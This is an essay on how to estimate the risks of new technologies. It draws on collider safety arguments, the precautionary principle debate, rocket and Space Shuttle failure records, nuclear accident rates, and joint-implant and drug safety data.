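The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, identified a gap in the safety case. The case relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature and the Earth is still here. But nobody can observe their own planet's destruction, so survivors would have this evidence however common such disasters were. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) calls the resulting error "anthropic overconfidence".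 Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year. This kind of reasoning is disputed, and Ord and colleagues note that the correction depends both on it and on a complex model of how planets form. The correction applies only to disasters that leave no observers, so it is irrelevant to plane crashes or drug reactions.

One objection to the flawed-calculation argument is that an error could just as easily have made the risk look too high. That is a good objection when the calculated risk is 10%, but when it is one in a billion, nearly any other answer would be higher. Another objection is that the argument may itself be flawed. Ord and his co-authors reply that even a reader who thinks the argument is 90% likely to be wrong should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

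The size of the increase depends heavily on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the report is flawed, which is the term people know least about. If that chance were 1 in 10, the overall risk in the example would be 1 in 10,000. If it were one in a million, the overall risk would be only 2 in a billion. Engineers can estimate this term from experience for bridges, since bridges with bad calculations behind them have collapsed. There is no such experience for the destruction of the Earth. The argument shows that a reader should not take one in a billion at face value, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

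The remedy for relying on one argument is to add a second that doesn't share its weaknesses. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three: that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep their electric charge, so any danger would already have shown up when cosmic rays made them, and that dense stars have survived long enough to rule out fast-growing ones. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, spoke of a probability below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

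A long operating record provides an independent check on a calculated failure rate. New technologies lack such a record, which is a sound reason to trust a new reactor's calculated rate less than an old reactor's. But n uneventful reactor-years can check a rate only down to about 3/n, so even ten thousand of them could not confirm a rate of one in a billion.

### Dangers that a clean record can miss

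Some harms take years to appear. Doctors once prescribed diethylstilbestrol, or DES, to prevent miscarriages, and it caused cancer in some of the daughters exposed to it in the womb. A study that followed the mothers for a year after the birth would have missed this, however many mothers it included. If a drug causes harm after 20 years and doctors have prescribed it for only five, no patient has been observed for long enough, even if a million people have taken it.

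A flaw that every copy shares can also stay hidden. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has its own 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing in a given year, while the cars in a second fleet of 1,000 share a software fault that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of crashing all of them at once. The expected number of crashes is one a year in both fleets. The first fleet has almost no chance of getting through ten years without a crash, but the second has a 99% chance. Ten years without a crash is therefore strong evidence against independent risks of this size, but almost no evidence against a shared fault.

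In 1993 a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip affected 3 to 5 million processors, so a user who checked a result on another of these chips could have got the same wrong answer. Copies of an AI model can also share errors. In an experiment in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten forecasting agents running on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, because they tended to get the same questions wrong. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, N forecasters are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With the measured correlation of 0.68, even a million copies would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent forecasters.

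Other harms begin only when use reaches a certain scale. A bug in a search routine in Java's standard software library went unnoticed for nine years because it caused errors only in very large lists. No number of searches of short lists would have revealed it. Widespread use of antibiotics has similarly bred resistant bacteria.

Some rare harms appear at scale only because there are more chances for them to happen. If one chatbot conversation in a million goes badly wrong, a test of 1,000 conversations will probably miss it, but the rate is the same before and after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict such failures by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolating to the larger number of queries after release. The forecast depends on later queries resembling the test queries, and it would not cover a harm that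 arises only because millions of people have started to rely on the same system.

None of these possibilities by itself justifies raising an estimate by a particular amount, but they limit how far a clean record should lower it. An analyst who thinks a drug has a 2% chance of causing cancer after 20 years should still think so after five years without a case, unless laboratory or animal studies provide other evidence.

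### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that some risks are unacceptable even if nobody can estimate them. Their argument concerns *ruin*, a loss from which a system cannot recover, as when a gambler loses everything or a species goes extinct.

Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin will probably survive it, and may then think it equally reasonable to take the same risk again. After 10,000 such risks the probability of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is above 99%. Some researchers conclude from this that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

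They measure harm by how long it lasts as well as how much it destroys. Because ruin is permanent, they treat it as an infinite harm, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small probability of it. On this view, cost-benefit analysis no longer works, and regulators cannot wait for evidence because the ruin would happen before they had it. They would therefore require anyone proposing an action with a suspected risk of ruin to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

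The paper limits this rule to harm that is both irreversible and systemic, meaning that it can spread through the whole system. Everything else, including local harms with heavy tails, is left to ordinary risk management. The paper excludes vaccination. It also excludes small-scale nuclear power, because a reactor accident does limited damage and people have studied the risks extensively. The rule would apply to large-scale nuclear power.

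They argue that genetically modified crops fall under the rule because the plants can spread, breed with wild relatives and become impossible to remove. Farmers also grow the same varieties over huge areas. Traditional breeders changed plants slowly and in one place at a time, so a harmful variety would usually die out before it spread. Novelty matters here because a new genetically modified crop has not been through that slow, local selection.

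This is mainly an argument about decisions, and a person could accept it and still think that a modified crop is very unlikely to cause a disaster. But the paper also argues that doubt about a model raises the probability of ruin itself. A flood wall shows how this can happen. If engineers expect the worst flood of the century to reach 6 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a 10-metre wall has about a 0.003% chance of failing. If the standard deviation is 2 metres, the chance is 2.3%, about 700 times as high. The expected flood is the same, but greater uncertainty makes a flood above 10 metres more likely. If the wall were only 5 metres high, below the expected flood, greater uncertainty would make failure less likely.

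The calculation about repeated risks assumes that the risks are equal in size and independent, so it does not always apply. If the chance of ruin is 1 in 10,000 the first time and halves with every repetition, the total chance never exceeds 2 in 10,000. The risks are not independent if a technology is either ruinous or harmless and nobody knows which, because surviving the first thousand uses is then evidence that it is harmless. That evidence is weaker if the ruin would be delayed or would begin only at scale.

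### Objections and replies

Old technologies can also cause harm beyond anything yet recorded. War is far older than genetic engineering, but its fitted average was still almost three times the observed one. In the Pareto example, incidents worse than any on record account for 22% of average harm for a technology with 10,000 recorded incidents, and 46% for one with 100. An analyst who allows for this hidden harm only in the newer technology overstates the difference between the two, because the older one's share is treated as zero instead of 22%.

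Taleb and colleagues would reply that things that have lasted a very long time have had many chances to cause ruin and haven't done so. This is reasonable as long as conditions stay the same. But they also worry about traditional crops when farmers everywhere plant the same one, which suggests that the ability to spread matters more to their argument than age.

A more technical objection is that analysts have to estimate the tail exponent, α, from little data. With 100 incidents from an exact Pareto distribution, the standard error of the usual estimate is about α/√n, or 0.12 when α is 1.2. The 95% range is then roughly 0.96 to 1.44. The hidden share is 24% at the top of that range, but the average is infinite if α is 1 or below. Real data make estimation harder because they usually follow a Pareto distribution only among the largest events, which leaves fewer incidents to estimate from.

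Taleb replies in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that an average derived from an estimated exponent is still better than the observed average, because relying on the observed average amounts to assuming that nothing worse can happen. There is also some evidence that estimates of the exponent tend to be too high. Weron showed in *Levy-stable distributions revisited* that, for one family of heavy-tailed distributions, a true exponent of about 1.8 can produce an estimate of about 3. With 100 incidents, an exponent of 1.8 instead of 3 would raise the hidden share from 5% to 13%. But Weron could not rule out a true exponent above 2 in his financial data.

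The objection is more serious for a technology with no incidents, because there is no data to estimate a tail exponent from. An analyst must then take one from a reference class or reason from physical limits, such as the amount of water a kettle can hold. *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) recommends limiting the largest possible loss, so that the exponent matters less. For example, building a plant far from any town limits the loss even if analysts disagree about the shape of the tail.

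The most common complaint about precaution is that it can be used to reject anything new, including a safer replacement. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong version of the principle forbids every option, including inaction, because every option carries risks. A regulator who delays a drug to avoid side effects may let patients die without it. A ban on asbestos leads manufacturers to use substitutes, some of which may also cause cancer. He thinks people find the principle workable only because they overlook some of the risks.

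Restricting the rule to systemic ruin answers much of this objection. Under the rule that Taleb and his co-authors propose, the costs and benefits of an ordinary drug or an asbestos substitute would be weighed as usual. They answer the complaint that nobody could even cross the road by pointing out that one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else. Ord and his co-authors faced the same objection, put as the claim that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world. They replied that not dropping it might do so too, and that the two possibilities cancel out because neither has a plausible mechanism. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers whether a claim of a big enough disaster could block almost anything, and replies that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny.

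These replies don't help when allowing a technology and banning it both carry a plausible systemic danger. Sunstein gives the example of nuclear power, where a ban could mean burning more coal and warming the planet. The two sides also disagree about golden rice, which is modified to provide vitamin A. Sunstein counts the lives it might save as a reason against a ban. Taleb and his co-authors compare the appeal to famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and say ordinary vitamin supplements could do the same job. Their comparison assumes the rice carries a real risk of ruin, which is the point in dispute.

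A replacement with a higher risk of rare disaster can still be the safer choice. Suppose an old refrigerant kills 10 people a year. A new one would kill 2, but would also carry a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 10,000. The disaster adds one expected death a year, for a total of 3, so a rule against any possible disaster would lead to 7 more deaths a year on average. Taleb and his co-authors could accept the new refrigerant if the disaster would stay local. If the disaster could end human life, they would reject the refrigerant however small the chance, while Sunstein would still compare its dangers with those of the alternatives.

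## Early failures of rockets, spacecraft and reactors

Analysts can study records of early failures in ordinary new machines even when a technology has had no disasters to count. Rocket records are the most useful because rockets fail often enough for analysts to count the failures. These records can show whether designs fail more often when they are new than they do later. It is harder to establish whether new designs also fail more often than their builders predicted, because few builders wrote down a careful prediction.

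### The first five launches

In the NASA-funded paper *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) examined how much safety calculations understate the risk of a new system. In a longer version a year later, Benjamin and colleagues tabulated launch failures for 19 rocket families up to 1999. Fifteen of the families had flown at least five times, and 21 of their first 75 launches (five per family) failed, or 28%. The failure rate across all launches by the 19 families was 7%.

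That fourfold difference overstates how much a typical rocket improved. Successful families fly more, so they dominate the 7%. The Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets alone account for 1,573 of the 3,665 launches, while the American Athena, which failed in two of its five launches, hardly affects the total. A fairer comparison counts each family equally and compares its first five launches with its own later ones. The 14 families in the table that flew more than five times failed, on average, in 27% of their first five launches and 9% of the rest, a threefold drop. Twelve of the 14 did better later. The exceptions were the Space Shuttle and Ukraine's Zenit, which had no failures in their first five launches and so could not improve.

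The pattern also continued after the 1950s. Rocket families that first flew by 1965 lost 10 of their first 30 launches. Later families lost 11 of 45, or about a quarter, although their designers had more experience.

### New and experienced developers

The US Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial rocket launches and has to estimate the risk of rockets that have never flown. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) gives the outcomes of first and second launches worldwide from 1980 to 2002, which the agency used to develop its method. Developers with no previous successful launch failed in 8 of 11 attempts, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18. If experience made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of experienced developers would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

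A later count found a much lower failure rate among experienced developers. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, found 15 failures in 151 first and second launches. Their rules for what to include differ from the FAA's in several ways:

| | FAA | Cross and Vesely |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1980–2002 | 1980–2017 |
| Rockets | Worldwide | American |
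| What counts as new | Generally, a design with little or no flight history | A new design, or an old one with a significant change such as a new engine or upper stage |
| Experienced developer | Has built a rocket with an estimated failure probability of 33% or less | Has at least five successful launches |
| Failures | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 151 (10%) |

The definition of "new" probably explains much of the gap. Cross and Vesely count nine versions of the Atlas 5 separately, although these differ mainly in their booster rockets and nose cones. Most parts in such a version have flown before. Chance may have contributed too, because five failures in 18 launches are compatible with a true failure rate from about 10% to 53%.

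Cross and Vesely also estimated the risk of a hypothetical new rocket part by part, assigning more risk to unproven parts. In the early flights they studied, upper-stage engines had failed 3 times in 148 uses, and the nose cone had failed to separate properly 3 times in 149. Combining the risks for the parts of a two-stage rocket with seven engines and motors gave a 13.4% chance of failure on its first flight. The estimate fell to 9% when they assumed that the solid-fuel motors, the upper-stage engines and some of the steering gear had already flown successfully on other rockets, and credited those parts with five flights of experience.

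### What NASA believed about the Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a *Florida Today* report on NASA's risk estimates when the flights began. Managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000, equivalent to about one loss in 270 years of daily launches, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

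Outside analysts disagreed almost as widely. According to Benjamin and colleagues, a 1982 study based on engineering judgement put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, while a 1983 study that made more use of failure data put it at about 1 in 35.

NASA later estimated what the Shuttle's risk had been at earlier points in the programme, before each redesign. The estimates, reported in *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), used the Shuttle's safety model as it stood after 30 years of flights and two fatal accidents.

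Hamlin's paper put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. The 1 in 9 in Pearlman's title comes from press coverage in February 2011, seven months before Hamlin presented the paper, and applied to each of the first nine flights. NASA has since kept to 1 in 12. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a NASA presentation (Boyer, 2017), charts the risk over a 30-year programme, evidently the Shuttle, from 1 in 12 at the start to 1 in 90 at the end. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) also cites Hamlin's paper for 1 in 12. That figure assumes that ejection seats, which only the first four flights had, reduced the risk somewhat. From the fifth flight until *Challenger*, the reconstructed risk was 1 in 10.

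A vehicle with those risks would have had about a 9% chance of completing 24 flights safely, so the Shuttle would have been lucky, but not extraordinarily so. After 24 safe flights, the upper bound on the risk per flight is about 12%, so the record did not rule out a risk of 1 in 10. Nobody could tell from the record whether the managers or the engineers were right, because even a vehicle with a 1 in 100 risk would complete 24 flights safely 79% of the time.

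A clean record can lead formal methods, as well as managers, to underestimate risk. Cross and Vesely cut their estimate of the hypothetical rocket's failure risk from 13.4% to 7% after one successful flight, and to about 1.3% after ten. Their prior therefore carries only about as much weight as one flight. The same calculation gives a risk of about 0.6% after the Shuttle's first 24 successful flights, but the reconstructed risk of its next flight was 10%.

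The count of zero losses also left out many warnings. A leaking seal in a solid-fuel booster destroyed *Challenger*. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists seal problems on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, including all of the last ten. Engineers already knew the seals could fail in cold weather. Benjamin and colleagues think NASA underestimated the danger largely because earlier flights had succeeded.

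### Measuring what a safety analysis leaves out

A *probabilistic risk assessment* lists the ways a system could fail, estimates the probability of each and combines them. It works well when designers can trace how one component's failure causes another's. It can miss stranger interactions, such as the one that destroyed the Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, in which a piece of foam insulation fell from the fuel tank and broke the wing. Benjamin and colleagues call such dangers *unknown or underappreciated risks*, meaning ones that the model omits or underestimates.

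They measured these risks for the Shuttle in four steps:

1. Take Hamlin's reconstruction of the total risk before a particular flight.
2. Find the entries for the two dangers that the accidents revealed, which were debris strikes during the climb and failure of a solid rocket motor.
3. Replace both entries with the much lower values from the end of the programme, as a stand-in for what analysts would have believed if the accidents had not happened.
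4. Add up the entries again to get the "known" risk, and divide the total risk by it.

For the Space Shuttle's first flight, the replacement lowers the risk from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42, so the total risk was 3.5 times the known risk. The ratio was about 5 just before the *Challenger* accident and about 3 before the 87th flight.

Nobody had made risk assessments for the earliest rockets, so the team used launch records. The Atlas had its tenth failure on its 19th flight, an initial failure rate of 53%. Repeating the calculation over successive flights produces a curve that falls steeply and then levels off. The team attributed the steep part mainly to unknown or underappreciated risks and the slower decline to known ones. For the Molniya and Soyuz rockets, the fitted curve for all risks starts at 72% and the one for known risks at 7.3%, a ratio of about 10.

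| System | Total early risk ÷ known early risk | Known early risk ÷ mature risk |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya/Soyuz | 10 | 2.0 |
| Shuttle | 5 | About 2 |
| Atlas | 3 | 1.6 |
| Delta | 1 | 1.7 |

Multiplying the two columns gives the ratio of each system's early risk to its mature risk. Early Molniya and Soyuz rockets were about 20 times as likely to fail as mature ones, but early Delta rockets were less than twice as likely to fail as mature Deltas.

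The "known" risks in this table were estimated in hindsight. The Shuttle's figure is what a detailed assessment might have found if anyone had done one. The real predictions were wrong by factors ranging from 3, for the 1983 study, to more than 8,000, for the managers. The ratio of 5 therefore estimates what competent analysts would have missed and excludes the managers' wishful thinking.

### Flying is not the same as fixing

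*Reliability growth* is the fall in a system's failure rate as use reveals faults and engineers fix them. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, and they fitted the same rate of decline to all four systems. They attribute the decline to each programme removing the cause of a failure as soon as it was discovered.

The Shuttle fits this curve badly: on the curve, its risk falls from about 1 in 8 to 1 in 12 over the first 25 flights, but in the reconstruction it rose from 1 in 12 to 1 in 10. Hamlin found no appreciable improvement in that period, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. The risk fell by about 40% with the redesign after *Challenger* and by about 35% with the changes after *Columbia*. It rose by about 80% in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's foam and more debris began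 to hit the orbiter. This change of material made part of the design unproven again after more than 80 flights.

Some faults remained through many flights because nothing had triggered them. Orr, who worked on the Shuttle's software, describes an error that could have cut off fuel to the steering jets in an emergency involving several engines. It was present from the first mission to *Challenger*'s last, and programmers found it in March 1986 while preparing a change for later systems. Each safe flight was some evidence that such faults were rarely triggered, but it did not remove them.

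The early Soyuz and Atlas rockets improved quickly partly because their frequent failures showed engineers what to fix. A system with few failures can improve as quickly only if its engineers find faults in other ways, such as by investigating near misses. An analyst therefore shouldn't halve the estimate of a new system's failure rate merely because it has completed 40 flights.

Reliability growth also occurs outside spaceflight. In data that J. T. Duane published in 1964 on electrical and aircraft equipment, early failure rates were up to 12 times the mature ones. For US Army helicopters, missiles and radar, they were up to 6 times as high. Benjamin and colleagues halve both numbers to allow for better technology, leaving factors of about 6 and 3 for risks that designers had missed or underrated. They based the halving on the Shuttle's experience. The original figures are the largest in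 each set of data, so a typical new machine probably improves less.

### Core melts and the 1975 forecast

Nuclear power is a rare case in which analysts published a detailed forecast early. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 for each year that an American power reactor operates. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about 1 in 5,000, or four times the forecast. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 2,000, or ten times the forecast. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times what the study predicted.

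The causes of the accidents give this some support. At Three Mile Island, the control room's instruments did not show the operators clearly what was wrong, a problem that the study had left out when estimating the chance of losing emergency cooling. Chernobyl began with mistaken actions by operators, a kind of error that risk analyses did not yet cover. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known risk, and that one accident in 15,000 reactor-years would be close to the forecast.

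But three accidents is a very small sample. At the forecast rate, the chance of three or more in 15,080 reactor-years would be about 4%, and the 95% range for the ratio of actual to predicted risk runs from about 0.8 to 12. The factor of 10 depends on ending the count soon after Chernobyl, which makes the rate look as high as possible. The forecast was also for American reactors, and only one of the three accidents, Three Mile Island, happened at one. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, however, and Benjamin and colleagues count them as a single accident. Counting each one would raise the ratio to between 6 and 7.

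Serious accidents have happened at both new and old reactors. The Three Mile Island reactor had been in commercial service for about three months and the Chernobyl reactor for about two years, but the Fukushima reactors were all more than 30 years old. These accidents are better evidence that early risk assessments can leave out important dangers than that new reactors are riskier than old ones.

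### Turning the ratios into margins

Benjamin and colleagues used these results to suggest how much to add to the calculated risk of a system before its first flight. They express the addition as a multiple of the known risk:

| Addition | Conditions | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | All four systems after 125 flights |
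| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, open management, no significantly new technology | Delta |
| About 2 | New technology, moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, somewhat hierarchical management | Atlas |
| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety first and open management | The Shuttle, if the improvements after *Columbia* had been in place from the start |
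| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, somewhat hierarchical management | Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | New technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, highly hierarchical management | Molniya/Soyuz |

"New technology" here includes existing technology combined in a new way or built on a much larger or smaller scale than before. If a full assessment puts a new spacecraft's known risk at 1 in 200, and its development resembles the Shuttle's, the addition is 4 in 200, which brings the total risk to 1 in 40. The table assumes that the assessment covers all the main dangers, so it can't correct for an assessment that leaves out half of them.

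The addition that Benjamin and colleagues call a margin is a correction to the estimate. It represents harm they expect based on past systems, so any allowance for caution is separate.

The table's figures are less firmly established than they look. The table distinguishes systems by their technology, schedule, priorities and management, but it is based mainly on four systems, and these conditions tended to occur together. The Molniya and Soyuz rockets combined the newest technology with the greatest haste, so we can't tell from their record how much each contributed. The Delta row is too high by the team's own measurements. They found a ratio of total to known risk of 1, which implies adding nothing, but the table would double the estimate for a similar rocket.

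### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The Shuttle's reconstructed risks depend on knowledge of what happened later. John Shannon, who managed the programme, told *Florida Today* that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. Hindsight can also distort the estimates. An accident looks likely once it has happened, even if it was a freak event, and analysts who know about two disasters will search harder for their causes than for possible causes of disasters that never occurred.

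The number of losses is a partial check on the reconstructed risks. Those risks imply about 2.4 losses in the first 25 flights, but there was only one. Even if every later flight had been as safe as the last ones, with a 1 in 90 risk of loss, the expected total for the programme's 135 flights would be about 3.7, compared with the two that occurred. A vehicle with those risks would have two or fewer losses about 28% of the time, so the reconstruction could be right, but the count gives no reason to think its risk estimates are too low.

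The engineers' risk estimate of 1 in 100 is close to the Shuttle's record, since it implies 1.35 losses in 135 flights and there were two. But the safety model suggests that the engineers were also too optimistic, as does the fact that NASA made the Shuttle safer after each accident, so its early risk was higher than its average risk. The managers' estimate was much further off. If it had been right, the chance of two losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

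Benjamin and colleagues looked for programmes with a history of disasters or near misses, because those are the ones in which missed risks come to light. Such a sample will exaggerate how much a typical safety analysis misses. Their method for the Shuttle would give a ratio of 1 to any programme that had no accidents to learn from, whether it was safe or lucky. The tally of first launches is less biased in this way because it includes rockets that succeeded from the start.

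Apparent reliability growth can also come from general advances in technology. A Soyuz launched in the 1990s benefited from decades of progress in materials and electronics as well as the lessons of earlier Soyuz failures. If general progress caused much of the improvement, a new rocket built today would start with that benefit, and multiplying a mature rocket's current failure rate by the old ratio of new to mature failure rates would overstate the new rocket's risk. The cause may not matter for a forecast, because a buyer choosing between a new rocket and a mature one cares only about which is more likely to fail.

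### Delta and the early airliners

The Delta was newer than the Atlas, having first flown two years later, in 1960, but it failed less often in its early launches. Its first launch failed and the next four succeeded, while three of the Atlas's first five failed. The Delta's designers had started from the Thor, which failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The Thor's failures had exposed most of the serious faults before the Delta flew.

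A single failure in five launches proves little, because a rocket with a 28% failure rate would do at least that well more than half the time. The Delta's longer record is better evidence, and so is the 10% failure rate in Cross and Vesely's list, which includes many variants of older rockets. Both suggest that an unproven design, rather than a recent first flight alone, raises the failure rate.

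Haste also seems to matter. Benjamin and colleagues cite a method for estimating human error in which a constant shortage of time makes mistakes five times as likely. They also think thorough testing before the first flight can make up for much of the disadvantage of new technology. Engineers tested the Shuttle's new features extensively before anyone flew in it, which may be why its accidents came from dangers they had noticed but underestimated.

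Airliners would make a good test of whether a technology is most dangerous when new, because they fly far more often than rockets. But the high loss rates of early jets such as the Boeing 707 cover each type's whole service life, so the test would require comparing each type's losses per departure in its first few years with those in later years.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows why such a comparison should include what has changed in a design as well as its age. The MAX was a new version of an aircraft that airlines had flown since the 1960s, and most of its design had a long record. Two MAX aircraft crashed within two years of the model's first passenger flight, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software new to the MAX pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

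## New implants, new drugs and false alarms

New products appear far more often in medicine than in aerospace. Australian surgeons used 75 new combinations of knee implant parts in 2017 alone, according to *Does Knee Prosthesis Survivorship Improve When Implant Designs Change?* (Lewis, Graves and colleagues, 2020). Hospitals also record many of these patients' outcomes. An analyst assessing a new implant can therefore use earlier new implants as the reference class and check how often they performed worse than the products already in use.

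### Why trials miss rare harms

Before selling a new drug, companies usually test it on too few patients to reveal a rare harm. Fortune (2017) reports that most approval trials involve fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Even a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000.

A harm that looks like an ordinary illness is even harder to detect. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug raises that to 1.2%. With 3,000 patients in each group, researchers would expect 30 heart attacks without the drug and 36 with it, a difference that chance often produces. If a million people then took the drug for the same length of time, it would cause 2,000 heart attacks.

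In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, report that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. A trial of 3,000 people would have had at most a 3% chance of including a case.

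Trial patients can also differ from those who later take the drug. The FDA approved cisapride for adults with night-time acid reflux, but many doctors later prescribed it to infants, 24 of whom reportedly died. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) cites this as an example of how widely doctors use new drugs before anyone knows their full dangers.

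### New hips and knees

Australia's national registry links nearly every joint replacement to any later *revision*, a repeat operation to remove, replace or add part of the artificial joint. Anand, Graves and colleagues used the registry in *What is the benefit of introducing new hip and knee prostheses?* (2011) to study models that came onto the market from 2003 to 2007. Nine of 33 new hip models and 8 of 28 new knee models had significantly higher revision rates than established models, and none had a significantly lower rate. By chance alone, only one or two of the 61 would be expected to have a significantly higher rate.

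But Anand and colleagues compared the new models with the combined results of the three best-performing established hips and knees. Many other established models would probably also do worse than the best three, so the result doesn't show that new prostheses fail more often than old ones in general. The result matters more to a patient whose surgeon could use one of the best three instead.

The study was also better at finding bad models than good ones. Suppose 3% of established prostheses need revision during the study. A new model used only 100 times, the minimum for inclusion, should then have about three revisions. Even with none, it would not count as significantly better, because an ordinary prosthesis used 100 times would also have none about 5% of the time. The finding that no new model was better was therefore almost guaranteed for the least-used models. A model with three times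 the usual revision rate, however, would be detected about two times in three.

Most new models were used fewer than 100 times. *Replacement of endoprosthetic implants within a two years follow-up period* reports that 266 were introduced, so the 61 in the analysis were fewer than a quarter of them. Surgeons may have abandoned some of the others because they worked badly, or may never have taken them up.

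Lewis and colleagues made a fairer comparison with the same registry. They compared 11 new knee systems with the models their manufacturers had designed them to replace, using records of 323,955 operations. Six of the new systems had lower revision rates, three were no different and two were worse.

This study probably makes new designs look better than they are. It included only systems with at least 2,000 uses and five years of follow-up, and surgeons would have dropped many bad designs before they reached that point. One successful knee, the Triathlon, accounts for three of the six improvements, because one version of it replaced two older models and a second version replaced another. Newer knees were also more likely to contain an improved plastic. Across the registry, 3.9% of knees with that plastic needed revision within ten years, compared with 5.7% of those with the older kind, so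 some of the improvement may be due to the material rather than the new shape.

Even successful redesigns could introduce new faults. Engineers had tried to make the joints more stable, but none of the 11 new systems had fewer revisions for instability, and four had more. Two of those four, versions of the Triathlon and the Legion, still had fewer revisions overall. Lewis and colleagues cite two other cases in which manufacturers shortened the keel that anchors the shin part of the artificial knee, and more of the implants came loose.

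Nieuwenhuijse, Nelissen and colleagues (2014), in *Appraisal of evidence base for introduction of new implants*, looked at five innovations instead of individual models. They found no meaningful improvement in how well patients' joints worked, and three of the five had higher revision rates in at least some registries:

| Innovation | Revision rate relative to established implants |
|---|---|
| Hip stems with a separate, interchangeable neck | 1.9 |
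| Knees designed to bend further | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Hips with a ceramic ball in a ceramic socket | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| One-piece, uncemented hip sockets | About 1 |
| Knees shaped for women | About 1 |

Averaging the middle of each range gives about 1.3. Five innovations are a small sample, and the review was part of a project that the FDA started after a disaster with metal-on-metal hips. Nieuwenhuijse and colleagues say they chose the five without knowing much about how the implants had performed. They left out the improved plastic in hips, which had done well so far, because only long-term wear could show its value. They also left out metal-on-metal hips, which had done badly, because others had already studied them.

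Older implants can perform poorly too. *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety* lists 35 knee brands still on sale that national registries have flagged for poor results, at least in some versions. The list includes the Attune, Journey and Legion, which were new systems in the comparison by Lewis and colleagues, and the Duracon, AGC and Advance, which were the older models in that comparison.

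### Warnings on new drugs

A *boxed warning* is the strongest warning on an American drug label, and the FDA can require one for dangers that may lead to death or serious injury. Lasser and colleagues followed 548 drugs approved from 1975 to 1999 and found that 56 of them, or 10.2%, later acquired a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons. Many of the drugs had been on sale for only a few years. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of getting a boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years, and a 4% chance of being withdrawn. Half of the withdrawals came within two years, but half of all the changes took seven years to appear. The FDA said the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002).

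In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) studied more than 200 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Fortune reports that nearly a third had a safety problem that came to light after approval, but only three were withdrawn. The share is higher than in the earlier study partly because the researchers also counted safety messages that the FDA sent to doctors.

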